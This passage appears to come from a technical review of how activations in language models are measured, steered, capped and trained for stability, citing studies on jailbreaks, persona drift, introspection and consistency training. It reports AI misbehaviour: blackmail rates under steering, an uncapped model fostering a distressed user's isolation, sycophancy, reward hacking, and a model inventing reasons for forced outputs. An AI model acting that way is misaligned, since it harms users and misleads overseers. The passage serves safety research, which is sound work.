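| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.69 |

An activation can be stable and still lead to a wrong answer. The smallest Gemma model answered 2 percent of the maths questions correctly, but its activations for them were more stable than those of Qwen2.5 32B, which answered 76 percent correctly.

In nine of the 16 models, average stability for facts was below 0.5, so the average displacement was larger than the typical distance between two facts. The facts may still have been distinguishable. Suppose the activations for two facts are 1 unit apart, and an alteration moves the first by 1.5 units at right angles to the line between them. The first activation is now 1.5 units from its original position and 1.8 units from the second fact, so it is still closer to where it started.

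A second score measures whether the facts keep their arrangement, which they can do even when every fact has moved. Shi and colleagues subtract the group's average, compute the cosine distance between every pair of facts of the same type, and check whether the pairs stay in the same order from closest to furthest.

The two scores only slightly improve predictions of wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding both to a prediction based on the model's output raised the AUC from 0.715 to 0.733, while adding CKA raised it only to 0.717. Comparisons of stability between models are also sensitive to the method. Shi and colleagues first use a fitted linear map to bring activations from different layers into a common space. Without that step, the ranking of models correlated with the original ranking at only 0.47, and without dividing by the distance between facts, the correlation fell to 0.23.

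### Stable answers with unstable support

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for underlying changes in models even when their answers stayed the same. They gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about photographs of plants, animals and landmarks. They then reworded or translated the question, reordered the options, or used a closer or more distant photograph of the same subject.

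The first stability score estimates how much a displacement of the activation reduces the original answer's lead over its rivals. Multiplying the displacement by the rate at which each answer's score changes with the activation gives the expected change in that answer's score. If the original answer leads by 4 and the displacement is expected to reduce that lead by 1, the loss is a quarter of the lead, and the stability score is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

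The second score asks whether the same parts of the activation support the answer. Shi and colleagues divide the channels into blocks and estimate how much each block adds to the correct answer's lead, ignoring blocks that reduce it. They then compare the two lists of contributions:

overlap = 2 × (sum of the smaller contribution in each block) / (sum of all contributions in both lists)

If two blocks contribute 6 and 2 before an alteration and 2 and 6 after it, the total stays at 8. But the overlap is only 2 × (2 + 2)/16 = 0.5, because most of the support now comes from the other block.

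In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B correctly placed a museum in Brisbane both after a rewording and with a closer photograph. The first score was 0.99 for the rewording and 1.00 for the photograph, but the overlap was 0.97 and only 0.43, respectively. Among correct answers in the top quarter on the first score, 12.4 percent were in the bottom quarter for overlap. This figure would be about 25 percent if the scores were unrelated, so the two tend to agree somewhat.

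Low overlap seems to indicate fragility. Shi and colleagues took answers given with similar confidence and repeatedly altered the images at random. 97.7 percent of high-overlap answers stayed the same through every alteration, compared with 89.3 percent of low-overlap answers.

The multimodal study also shows why raw displacement is a poor guide to failure. Only 2.2 percent of the displacement from rewordings and new photographs was in directions that affected the choice between answers. A simple formula using the original lead, the type of question and the type of alteration distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.835. Adding the size of the displacement raised the AUC to 0.868, while adding the first score raised it to 0.901. These formulas use the activation from the altered question, so they help explain a failure but can't predict it before someone asks that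 question.

### Do unusual activations predict failure?

EleutherAI tested whether a detector could tell when a model switches to an unreliable way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a question mentioned one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They fitted the mean and covariance of the activations on easy questions with accurate answers, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from that distribution to the activations on harder questions with new names.

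The detector's average AUC over ten sets of questions was 0.87. It scored at least 0.988 on seven of them but was unreliable on the other three, which covered science, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. The science questions were a particularly hard test because the answer was "true" for more than 95 percent of the easy ones and "false" for more than 95 percent of the hard ones. Using only the main directions of variation lowered the average AUC to 0.80, so the directions with less variation also contained useful information.

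However, the detector seems to detect the way of answering rather than the error. The average AUC was 0.87 on questions where the faulty rule and the accurate method gave the same answer, and 0.86 on questions where their answers differed. If the detector had responded to mistakes, it should have done much better on the second group. Unusual activations can therefore show that a model is working differently from usual, but someone still has to check whether the answer is wrong.

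The hard questions shifted the activations even when the model answered accurately. In one set, about city populations, the second-largest direction of variation separated the easy questions used to fit the detector from the hard ones. A detector fitted on easy questions may therefore raise false alarms just because a question is hard. A detector can also classify a harmful input as normal.

### A protocol for an open model

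The following test needs a model with public weights, software that records the model's activations, and about 200 short questions of one type, such as which country a city is in. The test needs this many because Shi and colleagues found that their score for how facts are arranged was reliable with 200 facts per group but much less reliable with 50.

1. Write four altered versions of each question. In the first, swap two neighbouring letters or replace one with a letter from a nearby key, leaving numbers alone. Reword the second, and add a harmless opening such as "Please answer this" to the third. In the fourth, replace the city with one from another question. Ask two people to check independently that the first three versions keep their meaning.

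2. End every prompt with the same word, such as "Answer:", and record the residual stream at its last token. Do this a quarter, half, three quarters and nine tenths of the way through the layers. Record the answer too, and how far its score exceeds that of the best alternative.

3. Divide the questions into two halves. Use the original questions in the first half to find each channel's mean and standard deviation, and standardise all activations with these values. Repeat the analysis later without the five channels that vary most. If the results change much, a few channels are dominating them.

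4. For each kind of alteration and each layer, average the displacements in the first half. This is the shared shift. Subtract it from each displacement in the second half, then calculate:

   ratio = ‖displacement − shared shift‖ / median distance between two original questions

5. Compare the ratios for the four versions. The version with a different city should have a ratio near 1, and a very different value suggests a mistake in the analysis. If typos give 0.3, the model is reacting much more to the fact than to the spelling. If they give 0.9, the activations are unstable under typos. Report the median and the largest tenth of the ratios, because an average can hide a few bad failures.

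6. Take the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, and see whether the ratio helps predict which altered versions it gets wrong. Compare a prediction that uses only the original lead with one that also uses the ratio. Test both on questions and a kind of alteration that played no part in fitting them. With only 20 wrong answers, the AUC can easily be off by 0.1, so use harder questions if the model makes few mistakes.

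7. For each wrong answer, replace the late-layer activation with the one from the original question and let the model answer again. Then do the same with an activation from a different question. If only the first replacement restores the right answer, the displacement probably helped cause the error. If neither does, the cause may be at another token or layer.

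## Steering and capping activations while a model runs

When an activation leaves its usual range, engineers can try to correct it by steering, which means changing activations while the model computes its answer. Steering leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged. It requires access to the model's internals, so people outside the companies that build closed models can try it only on models with public weights.

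### Adding a direction

The simplest kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction with norm 1, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation opposite to v. Researchers often add αv at every token, including those the model generates.

The Assistant Axis and the emotion vectors both come from differences between average activations. Another way to find v is to run the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and adjust v to make those examples more probable. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that vectors trained this way steer better than differences of averages and damage the text less.

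The effect of a given α depends on the norm of the activation being steered. A vector of norm 10 is small relative to an activation of norm 200 but twice as large as one of norm 5. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled their vectors to the average norm at the layer they steered, which they measured on real chatbot conversations. In Claude, adding a vector with 5 percent of the usual norm was enough to change the rate of blackmail.

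A large α creates the kind of extreme state that steering is meant to prevent. Suppose two unrelated prompts produce activations of norm 100, at right angles to each other and to v. Adding the same αv to both gives them a cosine similarity of:

α² / (α² + 100²)

This is 0.0025 for α = 5, 0.2 for α = 50 and 0.8 for α = 200. At α = 200, the next block receives much the same vector whatever the prompt was, as it does for tokens with massive activations. The text then tends to become odd or incoherent, so researchers look for a strength that changes the behaviour without ruining the writing.

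### How reliably steering works

As Lu and colleagues recount, Turner and colleagues had early success controlling the sentiment and topic of a model's text with vectors computed from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". Later researchers used many contrasting prompts to control traits such as sycophancy, and removed a single direction to influence whether a model refused a request. These results suggest a simple picture in which each direction stands for one concept, a longer vector means more of that concept, and adding two vectors combines their concepts.

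Hewitt used common language models to build counterexamples to the last two parts of this picture. In the first experiment, training produced a single direction that steered for four different tasks, including negative sentiment, and the task depended only on α. In the second, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the experiments don't show how often a vector computed as a difference of averages behaves the same way. Hewitt responds that nobody has defined what makes one vector more natural than another, though some directions may still act linearly in some contexts. Either way, a successful test at one strength doesn't guarantee the same effect at another. In a milder example, the "angry" vector in Claude increased blackmail most at a low strength.

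The effect of a vector also depends on the prompt. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports steering along a direction learned from the default assistant alone. When a model had to choose between two tasks, steering moved the chance that it chose the steered task from about 5 to 95 percent, averaged over six personas, and the effect was large for each. On open-ended prompts, however, the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, so steering could strengthen a persona that an engineer wants to suppress.

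Results also differ between models. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes directions for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner and verifier. Applying them at the paragraphs of a model's written reasoning where they seemed most useful improved accuracy in three models and substantially reduced it in one.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) comes closest to replicating the Assistant Axis. It extracts the axis again from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The new English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, so the extraction is repeatable. The axes in other languages were less similar to the English one, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs produced axes with a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only part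 of the gap. Translation errors could explain some of the rest, since a model translated all the prompts and no person checked them.

Yoo and colleagues then gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, with a jailbreak that told it to play a harmful character. The model gave clear and useful help in 51.1 percent of cases without steering, in 22.9 percent when they steered towards the assistant, and in 57.7 percent when they steered away. Using a language's own axis instead of the English one made surprisingly little difference. Steering away along it produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help, and strong steering towards the assistant worked about equally well with either axis.

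The reduction may overstate how much the model's judgement improved. Yoo and colleagues set the steering strength relative to the usual activation norm, and the rate fell to 22.9 percent at α = 0.75. If that means three quarters of the norm, a push at right angles to the activation would turn it by 37 degrees. A push that strong could also make the answers less useful overall, and a garbled answer to a harmful request counts as harmless.

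### How activation capping works

Ordinary steering moves every activation by the same amount, including those that need no correction. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, changes an activation only when its projection falls below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v. Suppose v has norm 1 and τ is 4. If the projection is 1, then min(1 − 4, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3v and the projection rises to 4. If the projection is 6, then min(6 − 4, 0) is 0, so nothing changes. Despite the name, the formula sets a floor on the projection, and replacing min with max would set a ceiling.

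This table compares capping with a steering strength chosen to make the same correction to the lowest projection:

| Projection before | After steering with α = 3 | After capping at τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 |

If ordinary text produces projections between 3 and 5, steering repairs the first activation but pushes the second, which was normal, out of range.

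The formula works only if v has norm 1. The difference between the two averages is usually much longer, so it needs rescaling first. If v had norm 2, each added copy of v would raise ⟨h, v⟩ by 4, so adding 3v would raise it from 1 to 13 instead of to 4.

Capping also doesn't change the part of an activation perpendicular to v. For example, the activation (−3, 4) has a projection of 0 onto (0.8, 0.6). A cap of 4 brings the projection back in range by moving the activation to (0.2, 6.4), but this increases the norm from 5 to 6.4. The activation is also still 5 units from the line along v, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary activation (3, 4). A capped activation can therefore lie outside the region where activations from familiar text fall.

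### Setting the cap

Lu and colleagues set a separate cap for each model and layer. They projected the about 912,000 answers used to build the axis onto it, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as caps. The 25th percentile best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving the models' abilities.

They add that the default assistant's average answer lies at about the same percentile, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. Most of the answers came from role-play, and the default assistant sits close to one end of the axis, so its average should lie above most of the others. This would make sense if they counted the percentile from the assistant end. The measurements by Yoo and colleagues also suggest that the cap is close to the assistant's normal position, because the default state lay just on the safe side of the cap in English and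 below it in all 30 other languages. Anyone who copies the method should check where the cap falls relative to ordinary answers, because a cap at the 25th percentile from the other end would correct only the quarter of answers furthest from the assistant end.

A cap this close to the average also affects ordinary states. If ordinary answers spread fairly evenly around their average, nearly half of them could start below the cap. The corrections to these answers are small, but Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, is not quite accurate in describing capping as a light touch that intervenes only when activations drift beyond a normal range.

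Capping one layer had no useful effect, perhaps because later layers partly undo the change. Capping worked best when applied at every token to layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and to layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Effects on harmful answers and abilities

With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent, according to Lu and colleagues, though Anthropic's own summary gives the figure as roughly 50 percent. The unsteered rate was 65 to 89 percent, so a relative reduction of 60 percent would leave 26 to 35 percent of the jailbreaks working. Without a jailbreak, harmful questions led to harmful answers at most 4.5 percent of the time.

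To see whether capping made the models less capable, Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | general knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | school mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | emotional intelligence | 171 |

The researchers found no loss of performance from capping, and some settings slightly improved scores. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken softer skills, but its 171 questions may be too few to detect a small decline.

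The fall of nearly 60 percent probably overstates the effect somewhat. The researchers tried four caps on layer ranges of three widths and many positions, then reported the best combination's result on the same kind of jailbreak they had used to choose it. With so many combinations, some of the best one's advantage is likely to be luck. A fairer test would use jailbreaks from another source, including some that don't rely on a character.

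### A replayed conversation

Lu and colleagues also sent the user messages from some worrying conversations to the capped model. In one of these conversations, a simulated user tells Qwen that they are afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. The uncapped model presents itself as a listener who will always be there. As the user withdraws from other people and considers drastic changes, it supports the plan, promises "I will be with you forever" and misses a possible allusion to suicide. Its projection onto the Assistant Axis falls slowly during the conversation. The capped model still offers emotional support but gently encourages the user to connect with other people.

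Because the replayed messages are fixed, any difference in the answers must come from the cap or from chance. But the later messages are still replies to the original, encouraging answers. A person who had received the capped model's advice might have written something quite different, perhaps less extreme. The replay therefore tests the capped model on a conversation that may be worse than the one it would have had, and it can't show whether capping would have helped the user. Lu and colleagues checked the simulated conversations by hand and recommend a study with real people.

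### What a cap might suppress

Some distance from the default assistant is useful, for example when a novelist wants a narrator with a rough, ironic voice. Requests for such voices lower the projection just as emotional disclosures do, and capping raises it again in both cases. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, so the unchanged scores don't show that the model keeps its full range. In the conversation about insider trading, the capped Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. That is the desired outcome, though it is only one example.

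The method also treats everything that makes a model an assistant as a single direction. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably wrong, since the model may represent some of it nonlinearly or store it in the weights without it appearing in the activations. An angel persona and a demon persona at the same distance from the assistant receive the same correction, although only the demon needs it.

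Applying a cap outside English could cause more trouble. Yoo and colleagues found that default states lay further below the English cap in languages with less text on the web. The cap would therefore change the average ordinary answer in every other language they tested, and change it most in those with the least web text. They measured only the projections and did not run a capped model in those languages, so the effect on its answers is unknown. Steering along the same axis transferred quite well to other languages, so a separate cap for each language may be enough.

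Lu and colleagues tested no frontier or reasoning models, and they switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Ding and colleagues found large and small shifts in character among both reasoning and non-reasoning models during long coding sessions. Reasoning evidently doesn't prevent these shifts, but it isn't yet known whether capping works as well in reasoning models.

### Use outside the laboratory

Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, released a public research demonstration in which people can chat with a capped and an uncapped model side by side.

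Anthropic uses activations in its products to monitor the model, not to steer it. Its probes flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's November 2026 article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. A false alarm from a probe can lead to an unnecessary check, while a badly chosen cap changes the answer. This may be one reason to prefer monitoring when a model serves many people in many languages.

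### Changing what a model says and what it does

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering that makes a model describe itself as careful also makes it act carefully. They applied the same vectors at the same strengths to four open models while each filled in questionnaires about risk and, in separate conversations, while it made risky or cautious choices in two tasks. They compared nine ways of finding the vectors, and used random directions to measure how much any push of that size would change the results.

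Vectors built from descriptions of a personality changed questionnaire answers more than random directions did in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. They did not have a larger effect than random directions in any of the 40 combinations with a behavioural task. Vectors built from a model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the effects of random directions, but left questionnaire answers within the range that random directions produced.

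Vectors built from direct instructions about the task weakly changed both. Much of that effect came from wording. When the researchers removed twelve directions linked to surface cues, mostly words about quantity, these vectors kept 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74 percent for vectors built from a model's own choices.

The directions that change a model's self-description are nearly at right angles to those that change its behaviour, so researchers can control them separately. Suppose adding (1, 0) makes a model take more risks and adding (0, 1) makes it describe itself as bolder. Adding (1, 1) does both, while adding (1, −1) makes the model take more risks but describe itself as cautious. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined one direction of each kind in real models, self-description and behaviour moved the same way in 91 percent of cases and in opposite ways in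 8.5 percent. When they reversed the self-description direction, the two moved in opposite ways in 77 percent of cases.

Risk-taking may be an unusually difficult case. Kocielnik and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had repeatedly failed to link what models say about risk to what they do. Similarly, people's answers about risk agree across questionnaires but correlate only weakly with their choices in experiments. Some other vectors do change a model's behaviour even though they weren't derived from its choices. For example, the emotion vectors in Claude were derived from stories.

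The Assistant Axis comes from role-play, which leaves open how far its effects extend. Capping reduced harmful answers as well as changing how the models described themselves. But Lu and colleagues did not test capped models as agents, which take actions over many steps rather than only answering questions. A developer who wants a capped agent to take fewer risks would have to measure the risks it takes, because the agent's description of itself could be wrong even when steering has changed that description as intended.

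### Can a model detect an injected state?

A model that could report disturbances in its own activations would be a convenient monitor. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could do this by steering them with known concepts. To get a vector for a word, he recorded the activation after "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average activation for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about.

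Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported a detection in 100 trials without an injection. It reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from an odd word in its own answer.

Lindsey tested whether the disturbance just made the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and the number of positive answers did not rise. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect an injection only because the vector made it more likely to mention the word. He told the model to pick a concept of its own if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention the word. It still reported the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

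Results from open models are less clear. *Introspection or entropy?* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment and check whether injection also pushes a model towards "yes" on factual questions unrelated to the concept. The post concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions needed to tell introspection from a report that merely varies with the model's state.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied that anything had been injected into its activations, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection that faded towards the final layers. After the model was given a document arguing that introspection in AI is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. False positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model had not just become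 more likely to agree.

The information in the model's guesses about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect guesses would provide log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong or vague.

Two studies traced how the detection might work. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that an injected concept activates features in the layers soon after the injection, and that these suppress later features which normally favour the answer "no". This explains why a model denies injections by default, and it fits poorly with a general bias towards "yes". In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten tokens, if any, had received the vector, a task in which a bias towards "yes" couldn't locate the right token. They found that certain attention heads responded more strongly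 to the concepts that models located more accurately.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that simpler factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Training may also complicate the results by teaching models to deny having mental states, which can hide a real ability as easily as a bias towards "yes" can imitate one. The review most directly weakens the case for introspection in open models. It doesn't refute the results from Claude Opus 4.1, which outsiders can't test in the same way, but Shiller argues that researchers with access to such models now have to show that theirs are different.

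So far these reports are unreliable, which matters more for keeping a model stable than whether they count as introspection. Even in the best case, Claude Opus 4.1 missed about four out of five injections after Lindsey had told it what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20 percent of the time without an injection and 42 percent with one, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the cause. It detected random vectors less often than concept vectors, in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much larger. The result for random vectors is more worrying because unusual inputs may shift activations in ways that match no familiar concept.

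### Recovering from a disturbance

Detecting a disturbance would not by itself remove it. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude read a sentence unrelated to bread and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced the answer to be "bread". When asked afterwards, Claude normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the forced answer, Claude more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the answer did not have a similar effect. A disturbed activation can therefore mislead the model when it later checks its own output.

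In one case, Claude began to explain why "bread" had come to mind, then withdrew the explanation as bizarre. This partial recovery probably came from Claude reading what it had just written. A strange state that leads to a plausible explanation would be harder to catch this way, and in another example Claude confidently defended its invented reason.

Instructions also have a limited effect on internal states. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". When he told them to think about the word, the activations for the sentence resembled the word's vector. When he told them not to, the resemblance was weaker but still stronger than for other words. Telling a model to ignore something may therefore leave a trace of it in the activations.

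Ding and colleagues found that adding a single reminder, or anchoring text, to long coding sessions largely restored the usual assistant style and raised the score of every model they tested. Unlike capping, this requires no access to the model's internals. But they scored only the text of the answers, so the anchor may have restored the assistant's style without returning the activations to their usual range.

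## Training a model to keep its internal states steady

Activation capping has to run whenever the model is used, whereas training changes the weights once and the model then runs as usual. The training methods differ in what they compare, what their loss (the quantity that training minimises) penalises and which weights they change.

The simplest method is ordinary training on unusual text. When Suresh and colleagues trained on misspelled stories, they left the typos out of the loss so that the model would learn to read typos but not to write them. The same approach helped Llama 3.1 8B only slightly, probably because the model had already been trained on many typos. More targeted methods compare the model's activations or answers on two versions of a prompt.

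### Feature alignment

Feature alignment uses an SAE to compare problem inputs with a reference group. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 jailbreaks from a public dataset called WildJailbreak, and another model judged whether each had worked. It counted 4,571 as successful and 5,367 as unsuccessful. The researchers recorded the SAE features at layer 19 for the last token of each prompt, and averaged them over the unsuccessful jailbreaks. Training then pulled the features of the successful ones towards that average:

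loss = ‖z(x) − z̄‖² / number of features

Here z(x) lists the feature strengths for a successful jailbreak x, and z̄ is the average for the unsuccessful ones.

The SAE stays fixed, and so do the model's original weights. The researchers trained only small additions called LoRA adapters, which they attached to the attention matrices before layer 19. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

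new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. The researchers used rank 4, so B has four columns and A has four rows, and together they have only 32,768 entries.

The loss can weaken features that successful jailbreaks have in excess, but it can add missing features only as a side effect. A ReLU feature that is off stays off under a small change to the activation, so the loss provides no direct gradient to switch it on.

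The shared target also tends to erase what is specific to a prompt. If a feature for vaccines is off in 99 percent of the unsuccessful jailbreaks and has strength 2 in the rest, its average is 0.02. The loss then pushes that feature from 2 almost to zero, even in a prompt about vaccines.

### What the jailbreak figures mean

On 1,988 prompts not used in training, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46 to 7 percent. Suresh and colleagues also report that 90.39 percent of the formerly successful prompts now failed. Together, these figures imply that some prompts that had previously failed now succeeded.

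Before training, about 914 of the 1,988 prompts succeeded. If 90.39 percent of those now fail, about 88 still succeed, or 4.4 percent of all the prompts. But the overall success rate after training is 7 percent, or about 139 prompts. The other 50 or so must be prompts that the original model had refused, about 5 percent of that group. Training may have weakened some refusals, or the judge may have scored borderline answers differently the second time.

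The measured side effects were small. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09 percent, and the model refused 3.0 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 3.5 percent. However, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the method works against new kinds of jailbreak. Some of the test prompts are also fairly mild. In one published example, the trained model refuses to write a fictional scene in which a pupil spreads rumours about a classmate.

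The researchers propose that a successful jailbreak pushes the model's internal state outside its usual region, where extra features interfere with refusal. Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful prompts. A gap was likely because the features were chosen for that correlation, but successful prompts also activated more features overall. A classifier that used only the number of extra features classified 67.8 percent of prompts correctly, so this measure of unusualness is a fairly weak sign of success.

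A simpler explanation is that the choice of target restores refusals. The target is an average over prompts that the model refused, so moving towards it means moving towards states that lead to refusal, however unusual the starting point. Aligning the features with those of ordinary, harmless requests instead would help to show whether the target or the removal of extra features is responsible. If extra features are the problem, removing them should restore refusals with that target too.

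### The same method on speech transcripts

Suresh and colleagues also applied feature alignment to automatic transcripts of speech, which contain misheard and wrongly split words. The model had to answer questions about passages, and each transcript had a clean written counterpart. They trained on 5,000 pairs, pulling the features for the transcripts towards the average for the clean passages, and tested on 5,351 other items. The scores are the percentages of answers that exactly matched a reference answer:

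| Text | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| speech transcripts | 49.45 | 58.33 | 8.88 |
| clean passages | 59.97 | 67.88 | 7.91 |
| gap | 10.52 | 9.55 | |

The trained model did almost as well on transcripts as the original model did on clean text. But it also improved on clean text, so the gap between its performance on clean text and on transcripts shrank by only about one point, which could easily be chance. If the method worked by removing features caused by transcription errors, the model should have improved little on clean passages, which contain no such errors.

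Most of the improvement must come from something useful for both kinds of text, which may be the form of the answer. "It happened in 1985" scores zero if the reference answer is "1985", so a model can gain points by answering more briefly. An average over thousands of passages contains little information about any one of them, but it could still contain information about how to answer. The researchers could test this by aligning clean passages with the clean average. If the scores rose just as much, correcting the errors would not be the reason for the improvement.

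### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training gives each prompt its own target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which adds something that should not change the answer, such as a jailbreak or a user's wrong opinion. The loss compares their activations:

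loss = average over layers and matching tokens of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h comes from the model in training and h₀ from a frozen copy of the original. If both could change, the model could bring the loss to zero by producing the same activations for every prompt. Freezing the copy prevents this by keeping the targets for different prompts separate. For example, a model that produced the same activations for questions about 5 milligrams and 5 grams would have a higher loss.

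The comparison covers only the longest identical ending of the two prompts. For "Is 5 mg a normal dose?" and "I doubt it, but is 5 mg a normal dose?", that ending is "5 mg a normal dose?", because "Is" and "is" differ in capitalization. Training on all token positions made the models' behaviour diverge, probably because it forced unrelated words to have matching activations. A typo in the last word would leave almost nothing to compare.

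Because the loss averages raw squared distances, layers with larger activation norms contribute more to it. A displacement equal to a tenth of the activation's norm adds 1 to the sum if the norm is 10, and 100 if the norm is 100. The researchers changed only the weights in the attention blocks.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues estimated how much perfect consistency could achieve. They overwrote the activations of the wrapped prompt with those of the clean one at every layer and every prompt token. Gemma 2 2B then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without overwriting and 65 percent when they overwrote a single layer. Training raised the figure only to 64 percent, which is about two fifths of the gain from overwriting every layer.

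### Steady answers without steady activations

Irpan and colleagues compared this method with an older one, bias-augmented consistency training, which ignores activations. It records the model's own answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong suggestion, and how often jailbreaks from a test set called ClearHarm succeeded, in percent:

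| Model | Resisted: before | activation training | answer training | Jailbroken: before | activation training | answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

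Training on answers and training on activations work about equally well against wrong suggestions, but training on answers stops far more jailbreaks. It also makes Gemini answer fewer harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Gemini answered 98.1 percent of them before training, 95.2 percent after training on activations and 73.1 percent after training on answers.

Irpan and colleagues say that activation training tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU than training on answers, but their results are mixed. Activation training against wrong suggestions lowered the scores of Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 2.5 points each, more than training on answers did, and slightly raised the scores of the other three models.

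The researchers also measured the distance between the activations for clean and wrapped prompts as they trained Gemma 3 4B. Training on answers increased the distance, although the model resisted wrong suggestions about as well as after activation training. Training can therefore make a model's behavior more consistent and its internal states less so. Developers who want steady activations, for example because a monitor reads them, can't assume that training on answers will produce them.

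Consistency training also copies any faults in the reference. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreaks whose clean version the model had refused, because a model that answered both could learn to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on models that each had a known fault. Activation training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in all 20 trials, by an average of 55.2 percent. But in the sycophantic model, it increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percent and reduced it in only 2 of 20 trials.

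This seems to contradict the results from Gemma, where the same method made models less sycophantic. The reference states may explain the difference. A Gemma model that reads a question without the user's opinion has no opinion to copy, whereas a strongly sycophantic model may be sycophantic even in its reference state. Researchers have since extended consistency training to persona drift, according to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). The same caution applies, because the training can only return a model to its original character.

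### Training against the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training does not need pairs of prompts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues described it in 2024, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. At each training step, a search looks for the small displacement δ that does most harm when added to an activation h. The model then learns to answer well in spite of it:

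minimise over the weights: the largest value, for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(h + δ)

The number ε limits the size of the displacement. Suppose the right answer leads by 2, and its lead falls by 4 for each unit of movement in the most damaging direction. A displacement of 0.3 in that direction cuts the lead to 0.8, and one of 0.6 puts the right answer behind by 0.4. If ε is 0.6, training has to increase the lead or make it less sensitive to movement in that direction.

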